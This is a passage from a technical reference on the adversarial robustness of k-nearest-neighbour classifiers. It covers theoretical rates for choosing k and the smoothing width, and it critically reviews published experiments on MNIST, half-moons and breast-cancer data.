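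Zhang and colleagues give an example with d = 1, β = 1, α = ½ and r = n^(−1/2). The best ordinary rate is n^(−1/2). The best adversarial rate is r^(3/4) = n^(−3/8), but a classifier that keeps the best ordinary rate is guaranteed an adversarial rate of only n^(−1/3). An attack fixed in advance would add only a term of r^(3/2) = n^(−3/4), so the rate would stay at n^(−1/2).

The table shows the result for a million training points, where r is 0.001. It was calculated for this reference and leaves out all constants.

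| Smoothing width | Ordinary excess risk | Boundaries left | Boundary susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 (best for accuracy) | 0.0010 | 10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.032 (best rate under attack) | 0.0056 | 5.6 | 0.0056 |

The larger width removes almost half of the boundaries, but the ordinary excess risk rises more than fivefold. The sum of the two risks is about 0.011 in both rows, so the wider smoothing has no clear advantage at this sample size. The two adversarial rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only 1.8 at a million points. With 10¹² points, the sums would be about 0.00010 and 0.00006. In this example, the conflict between the two rates matters much only when the sample is enormous.

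The conflict also requires a complicated η. If η is smooth and crosses one half with a non-zero slope along a single boundary, α is 1 and β can be 2 or more. The attack term is then r, and the main part of Zhang and colleagues' bound on boundary susceptibility does not depend on the smoothing width, as long as it is large enough to average out the noise.

### From smoothing width to k

A region of width h in d dimensions contains about n × h^d training points if the data are evenly spread. Taking this number as k gives

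k ≈ max(n^(2β/(2β+d)), n × r^(d/(β+1))).

In the one-dimensional example with a million points, the widths of 0.010 and 0.032 correspond to about 10,000 neighbours for accuracy and 32,000 for robustness.

This translation is a heuristic because Zhang and colleagues' upper bound is for local polynomial classifiers. These divide the cube into cells, fit a polynomial to the labels in each cell and predict 1 where the polynomial is at least one half. Along a line through a cell, a polynomial of degree p can cross one half at most p times unless it equals one half all along the line, and the proof uses this to limit the length of the boundary. A k-NN vote has no such limit because it can change whenever one neighbour replaces another, so the predicted label may switch back and forth near a true boundary.

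The flickering extends over a distance of about n/(2k²) in one dimension when η has slope 1 and the inputs are evenly spread, according to a rough calculation made for this reference. Moving the input by s replaces about ns of the k neighbours. This changes the share of votes for class 1 by s on average, with a random variation of about √(ns/2)/k. The variation exceeds the average change until s reaches about n/(2k²). For a million points, this distance is about 0.005 at k = 10,000 and 0.0005 at k = 32,000.

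At k = 10,000, the flickering extends well beyond the attack radius of 0.001 and can expose several times as many inputs as a single clean crossing would. At k = 32,000, the flickering exposes few additional inputs. Raising k from 10,000 to 32,000 may therefore improve the robustness of k-NN more than the table for smoothing widths suggests.

In the plane with β = 1, the formula simplifies to the larger of √n and nr:

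| Attack radius r | k at n = 10,000 | k at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 50,000 |

The common choice k = √n is therefore suitable here only for attack radii up to about 1/√n. These values of k are meant for the least favourable η with the given smoothness, and can be much larger than necessary for a single clean boundary.

In high dimension, the attack radius hardly affects the k that the formula gives. With d = 10, β = 1, r = 0.05 and a million points, accuracy alone requires a width of 0.32, while the attack requires only 0.22. The formula then gives k = 10, which is below the threshold of about 27 for outvoting 10 per cent label noise everywhere.

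### Why a fixed radius points to k proportional to n

If r is fixed as n grows, the first term of the formula shrinks to zero as a share of n, but the second stays at r^(d/(β+1)). In two dimensions with β = 1 and r = 0.05, k would remain at about 5 per cent of the sample. This seems to contradict the theorems on growing k, which require k/n to go to zero.

The theorems on growing k compare k-NN with the Bayes classifier, while the rates of Zhang and colleagues concern the best that any classifier can do on distributions that may include stripes too thin to be worth keeping under attack. To remove a stripe, k-NN needs a neighbourhood about as wide as the stripe, and a neighbourhood that wide contains a fixed share of the data.

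In one example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η is 0.4 for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0.6 elsewhere. The Bayes classifier predicts 0 in the middle interval and has an accuracy of 0.60. At r = 0.05, an attacker can change its prediction for a fifth of all inputs, so its astuteness is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A classifier that always predicts 1 has a higher astuteness, 0.56. Making the jumps in η slightly gradual would satisfy the smoothness condition without changing these figures much.

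If k/n goes to zero at a suitable rate, k-NN learns the stripe and its astuteness tends to 0.48. With k = 0.5n, the neighbours of an input at the centre of the stripe include enough points from outside it to give class 1 an expected 52 per cent of the vote. For large n, k-NN then predicts 1 everywhere and its astuteness is 0.56. At r = 0.01, however, learning the stripe is better, because the Bayes classifier has an astuteness of 0.576. The right k/n therefore depends on r and on the shape of η, and it cannot be calculated from a theorem with unspecified constants.

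The conflict disappears if r shrinks as n grows, because r^(d/(β+1)) and k/n then both go to zero. It also disappears for a fixed r if the Bayes classifier is the best choice under attack, as in the flipped-label square at r = 0.05.

Choosing k proportional to n can also make sense without an attacker. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta consider an η that stays at least a fixed distance from one half and changes gradually relative to probability mass. The neighbours then only need to be close enough to keep the average label on the correct side of one half. With k a suitable fixed share of n, the probability that k-NN disagrees with the Bayes classifier falls exponentially as n grows.

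### Choosing k from held-out data

In practice, α and β are unknown. Zhang and colleagues choose the smoothing width by fitting candidates to one part of the data and comparing their errors under attack on the rest. Their theorem about this comparison covers any finite list of classifiers fitted to the first part, whether or not they use polynomials, so the list can consist of k-NN classifiers with different values of k.

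For N candidates and m held-out points, the expected adversarial excess risk of the selected classifier is at most twice that of the best candidate, plus a term of order

(log(2N)/m)^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The theorem assumes the margin condition but not smoothness. Zhang and colleagues hold out n/log n points, which is about 72,000 when n is one million. With that many held-out points, 50 candidates and α = ½, the extra term is about 0.003, ignoring its constant.

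This selection has to use the attack radius that matters in deployment, since held-out accuracy alone tends to favour a k that is too small. It also requires the exact error under attack, which is difficult to compute for k above 1. An approximate attack misses some wrong votes, and it may miss more for a small k, whose wrong votes occur in many tiny regions. The comparison could then select a small k because the attack missed its errors.

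## What the experiments have tested

The theorems predict how the astuteness of k-NN changes with k and the sample size n. A fair test has to vary k and n separately, since a rule such as k = √n changes both at once. It needs known label noise, because nobody can calculate the astuteness of the Bayes classifier without knowing η. It also needs robustness radii that are exact or have a proven lower bound, because a different attack might succeed where one has failed.

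The flipped-label square could meet all three requirements. The table gives a rough calculation, made for this reference, of what the theory predicts there at r = 0.05. The 37-NN figures hold with about 95 per cent probability, and the Bayes classifier has an astuteness of 0.81.

| n | Astuteness of 5-NN, at most | Astuteness of 37-NN, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
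| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.80 |

In the plane, a computer could run this test without a clever attack, by checking one by one every set of nearest neighbours that a point within 0.05 of the input can have. There are about 700 such sets for k = 5 at n = 10,000, and at most about 570,000 for k = 37 at n = 1,000,000. Each experiment below meets only some of the three requirements.

### Attacks that weaken as k grows

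Exact radii are quick to compute for 1-NN. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* reports them for 100 correctly classified MNIST images, which took about three minutes in total. The average radius was 1.491 in straight-line distance. An attack that moves the input straight towards a nearby image of another class needed 1.851. One that moves it towards the average image of another class needed 4.561, so even at k = 1, relying on a poor attack can overstate robustness about threefold.

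For larger k, there are more regions, and each is more complicated. Yang and colleagues show that the region belonging to a set of k neighbours can have up to k(n − k) faces. With n = 1,000 training points, the maximum is 999 faces for 1-NN and 4,975 for 5-NN.

Researchers therefore use approximate attacks, and better ones keep lowering the measured robustness of the same classifiers. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) criticises an earlier gradient-based attack for finding unnecessarily large shifts, which can make an evaluation inaccurate. Its own attack also defeats other k-NN-based defences, using much smaller shifts than earlier work had reported. Sitawarin et al., in *Adversarial Examples for K-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, search outwards from the input through neighbouring regions until they reach one with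 a different label. They have to approximate this search for large k, but on various datasets it still finds smaller shifts than the methods they compare it with.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* provides the clearest measurements at several values of k, using MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8. The table gives averages over 100 correctly classified test images. The true average radius lies between the certified lower bound and the result of the best attack.

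| k | Certified lower bound | Best attack | Attack towards a nearby group of the other class | Attack towards the average of the other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 | 2.894 | 5.282 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 | 3.718 | 5.241 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 | 3.903 | 5.205 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 | 4.085 | 5.191 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 | 4.173 | 5.176 |

It is unknown whether 9-NN is more or less robust than 1-NN. From k = 1 to k = 9, the robustness estimate from the best attack rises by 52 per cent, while the certified bound falls by 4 per cent. The estimate is 10 per cent above the bound at k = 1 and 73 per cent above it at k = 9. The true average for 9-NN could therefore be anywhere from 12 per cent lower to 67 per cent higher than for 1-NN.

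Both bounds probably get looser as k grows. To defeat 9-NN, an attacker must get five images of the wrong digit among the nine nearest. The attack tries groups of five and stops at the first that works, but there are far more groups of five than single images, so it may miss one that needs a shorter shift. The certificate is calculated from each obstacle to each wrong-digit image separately. A real attacker has to overcome all the obstacles with the same shift, which can be longer than any one of them requires.

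These images also have few wrong labels, and in a noise-free region any fixed k is robust with enough data. A clear trend in k would therefore not have been evidence for or against the theorems about label noise.

### A much larger k on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner tested k = 75 on the raw pixels of all ten MNIST digits. Their attack needed an average shift of 3.14. At attack radii of 1, 2 and 3, the classifier still labelled 89, 77 and 56 per cent of the test images correctly.

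For 1-NN on the same pixels, the triangle inequality gave a guaranteed radius that averaged 0.96. The guarantee covered 41 per cent of test images at a radius of 1 and fewer than 1 per cent at a radius of 2. These numbers don't show that 75-NN is more robust than 1-NN, because the attack overstates the robustness of 75-NN and the guarantee understates that of 1-NN.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* gives an exact average of 1.49 for 1-NN, which is a fairer comparison, although it comes from a different selection of test images. The 75-NN figure is about twice as large, but much of the difference may be due to the attack. When Sitawarin and Wagner ran the attack against a 1-NN classifier that uses features from a neural network, it needed an average shift of 1.82, while the guaranteed radius averaged 0.86. They attribute this gap partly to the loose guarantee and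 partly to the attack's failure to find the smallest shift that works.

The attack did worse against another of their classifiers, which applies 75-NN to features from an adversarially trained network, so that classifier at first looked very robust. A slower attack that uses only the predicted labels then found much smaller shifts, averaging about 2.0 on the first 100 test images.

Sitawarin and Wagner believe that a k above 1 gives more robustness, but their experiments don't settle the question, and they leave a guarantee for large k to future work.

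Ordinary accuracy, measured without an attack, was 96.8 per cent for 1-NN and 94.6 per cent for 75-NN. This supports the prediction that a large k hurts where data are sparse.

### Separated classes

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested their 2020 theorem on half-moons, a standard artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. They increased n and computed exact radii for 1-NN, measuring the size of a shift by the larger of its two coordinate changes. Without noise, the crescents are far enough apart that a perfectly robust classifier exists at r = 0.1.

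1-NN's astuteness rose to 1 as the sample grew, while the histogram classifier's settled at 0.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri suggest this is likely because the histogram's cells shrink as data accumulate, so more positions near the crescents fall in empty cells and get the default label.

This result supports Corollary 14, but only for k = 1. According to the corollary, k-NN becomes robust on separated classes if k/n goes to zero. A test with k = √n would show whether the extra neighbours delay convergence.

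In a second experiment, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to the positions of the points. They then pruned the training data, keeping the largest subset in which points of different classes were more than 0.2 apart. At r = 0.09, astuteness settled at about 0.8 for 1-NN and 0.7 for the histogram.

Their theory predicts that pruned 1-NN approaches the highest astuteness any classifier can have at that radius. The experiment doesn't report this maximum, so 0.8 could be the best possible result or fall well short of it. It also omits 1-NN without pruning, so the benefit of pruning is unknown.

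Real images are a harder test of separation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* reports the exact error of 1-NN when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.1. On MNIST, the error rises from 3.4 per cent to 27.1 per cent, so the astuteness is 0.73. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the error rises from 23.5 to 78.3 per cent.

Images of different digits in MNIST are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at a radius of 0.1. The 1-NN classifier's 27 per cent error is consistent with the prediction that separated classes are not enough for robustness if the sample leaves large gaps. This result does not directly test the cover condition, because the classifier finds neighbours by straight-line distance while the attacker's limit applies to each pixel.

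A small convolutional network was more accurate than 1-NN when neither was attacked but less accurate under the same attack, where its error reached about 82 per cent on both datasets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* does not conclude that 1-NN is the better model, because 1-NN has a high error on more complex images, such as those in CIFAR-10, even without an attack.

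### Label noise and the growth of k

The main theorems about k concern label noise. A k-NN classifier with a fixed k loses its robustness as n grows (Theorem 3.1), and a k that grows faster than log n is enough to keep it (Corollary 12). Wang and colleagues proved Theorem 3.1 but compared only versions of 1-NN in their experiments.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, who proved the second, tested kernel classifiers instead of k-NN. In their 2021 experiment, they used artificial data on overlaid circles and flipped each label with probability 0.2, so the Bayes classifier has an accuracy of 0.8. They measured astuteness over the adaptive regions V_x^κ for κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

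With a kernel whose weights fall exponentially with distance, astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values of κ, though more slowly for the larger regions. With a kernel whose weights fall only as a power of the distance, accuracy was good, but astuteness did not converge and was worse for larger κ. The theorem on weighted votes covers the first kernel but not the second, which violates one of its conditions.

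This supports the general theorem behind Corollary 12 but doesn't test the log n threshold, because the experiment involves no k. The results are also imprecise, since each is an average over three trials of 20 test points. If the true astuteness is 0.8, an average over 60 independent points has a standard error of about 0.05, so the experiment can't reliably distinguish 0.75 from 0.8. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge that the test set is small but say it is enough for a rough check of convergence.

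The experiment looked for errors by testing a grid of points in each region. If it were repeated with k-NN, a grid would miss more errors as k grows, because wrong votes would occupy a smaller share of the space. For example, with 9-NN in the flipped-label square at n = 1,000,000, a grid with a spacing of 0.005 puts about 314 points within 0.05 of an input. According to a calculation made for this report, the grid finds a wrong vote about 24 per cent of the time, although one exists within that distance at least 54 per cent of the time.

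These experiments therefore tested neither the failure of fixed k nor the log n threshold for k-NN classifiers. The closest evidence comes from regression. In Peng and Yang's simulations, the loss under attack rose with the sample size for an estimator that fits noisy data exactly.

### The cleaned 1-NN and data density

Wang and colleagues tested their cleaned version of 1-NN on three datasets:

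- Half-moons in two dimensions, with 2,000 training and 1,000 test points and a noise level of 0.2.
- MNIST images of 1 and 7 in 784 dimensions, with 1,000 training and 500 test images of each digit.
- Abalone, where the task is to tell from seven physical measurements whether a shellfish is older than 10.5 years, with 500 training and 100 test examples.

The experiments compared 1-NN on cleaned training data with ordinary 1-NN and with two versions of 1-NN trained on the original data plus attacked copies of it. In white-box attacks, the cleaned version was the most accurate on half-moons and Abalone at every attack radius. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate than the others at small radii and more accurate at large ones. Black-box attacks reduced every method's accuracy less than white-box attacks did.

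Wang and colleagues conclude that cleaning works best when the training set is large relative to the number of dimensions. Their results are consistent with this, but the three datasets also differ in noise, shape and difficulty. Changing the size of the training set within one dataset would isolate the effect of density.

One of their white-box attacks finds the nearest training point with a different label and moves the input exactly r towards it. If that point is much closer than r, the input ends up well past it. The printed formula gives the opposite direction, presumably because of a sign error.

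In the flipped-label square with n = 10,000 and r = 0.05, the nearest wrong label is on average 0.016 away. We calculate for this reference that 1-NN would still label about 82 per cent of the attacked inputs correctly, the same as without an attack, although its true astuteness is close to zero. More data would make this worse by bringing wrong labels closer, so that the attack overshoots them by more. The attack therefore could not detect the failure that Theorem 3.1 predicts. For 1-NN, also trying shorter steps would largely fix this.

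The settings for the cleaning step also limit what the experiment tested. Wang and colleagues set the margin Δ to 0.45, so the step accepts a vote among neighbours only if more than 95 per cent of their labels agree. By their formula, each vote uses about 157 of the 2,000 training points on half-moons and MNIST, and about 136 of the 500 on Abalone.

With 10 per cent of labels flipped at random, only about 1 per cent of such polls would reach 95 per cent agreement. Hardly any points would then count as reliable, and the method would reduce to pruning. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cleaning under evenly spread label noise. Theorem 4.2, which guarantees a robustness radius for the cleaned classifier, is also untested, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy under attack instead of radii.

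### Intrinsic dimension

The theorem of Amsaleg and colleagues predicts that, as intrinsic dimension rises, a relatively smaller shift can change which training point is nearest. Sitawarin and Wagner took measurements that can be roughly compared with this prediction. They applied 75-NN to MNIST pixels and to features from several neural networks, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each, and measured how strongly each network can stretch a small change in the input.

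| What 75-NN uses | Intrinsic dimension | Stretching of small changes | Average shift found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 12.9 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Features from a network that reconstructs its input | 14.5 | 1.5 | 3.07 |
| Features from a probabilistic version of that network | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.09 |
| Features from an ordinary classifier | 8.5 | 26 | 2.11 |
| Features from a classifier trained to group images by class | 7.0 | 38 | 1.71 |

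The two versions with the highest intrinsic dimension needed the largest shifts, whereas they would have needed the smallest if dimension alone determined robustness. They also amplify changes in the input the least, which may matter more than dimension. The comparison neither confirms nor refutes the theorem, because the theorem has little bearing on a vote among 75 neighbours and the attack is approximate.

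### Choosing the amount of smoothing under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a classifier should smooth more under attack. Their method, ALPHA, applies their held-out selection to local polynomials on each of 11 random splits of the data, then takes a majority vote. They tested attack radii from 0 to 0.08 and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

In the first simulation, 400 inputs lie between 0 and 1 and η(x) = ½ + ¼(2x − 1)|2x − 1|, which flattens out where it crosses one half. Zhang and colleagues compared widths chosen by error under attack with widths chosen by ordinary error. Those chosen by error under attack gave lower adversarial risk, by a margin that grew with r, and raised ordinary excess risk only modestly. Boundary susceptibility rose sharply with the widths chosen by ordinary error.

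This supports the advice to choose the smoothing width at the attack radius that matters. But the labels in this example are very noisy. The Bayes classifier has an accuracy of only 0.583, according to a calculation made for this reference. At r = 0.08 its astuteness is 0.503, barely above the 0.5 of a constant classifier. A method that ignores the inputs could therefore do almost as well as the Bayes classifier at the largest radii.

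A second simulation, with n = 3,000, tested the predicted conflict between accuracy and robustness. Its η is above one half for most inputs beyond 0.25 but falls below one half in two stripes, each about 0.10 wide. For each limit on ordinary excess risk, Zhang and colleagues used the true η to pick the fitted classifier with the lowest adversarial risk among those within the limit. As they loosened the limit, adversarial risk hardly changed at first, then fell and levelled off.

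These three ranges match the theory, so the simulation supports the predicted shape of the trade-off. It doesn't test the predicted exponents, because that would require several sample sizes.

Smoothing by different amounts in different directions also lowered the risk when η was rough in one direction and smooth in the other. With 200, 400 and 600 training points, the reduction was noticeable at small attack radii but faded at larger ones.

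All three simulations concern local polynomials. No experiment has tested the formula that converts a smoothing width into a value of k, or the calculation that a larger k makes votes flicker less near a boundary.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ALPHA with pruned k-NN and the cleaned 1-NN on simulated data with stripes and on breast-cancer data. In the simulation, ALPHA had the lowest risk at small and moderate attack radii for all three sample sizes.

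The breast-cancer data contain 569 cases, 357 benign and 212 malignant. Zhang and colleagues used three measurements of the cell nuclei, rescaled by rank to lie between 0 and 1. They trained on 80 per cent of the cases, tested on the rest and repeated this for 100 random splits. Averaged over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08, the test error was 0.0635 for ALPHA, 0.0892 for pruned k-NN and 0.0961 for the cleaned 1-NN. Two adversarially trained neural networks had errors of 0.0679 and 0.0701.

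Each test set has about 114 cases, so on average ALPHA made about three fewer errors per split than pruned k-NN and half an error fewer than the better network. The nearest-neighbour methods had higher errors at every radius, including zero, so part of their disadvantage is lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

Zhang and colleagues did not vary k, so the comparison provides little evidence about its effect. The sample is also too small to show how a fixed k fails in dense, noisy data. If the three measurements were independent, a ball of radius 0.08 would contain, on average, only about one of the 455 training points.
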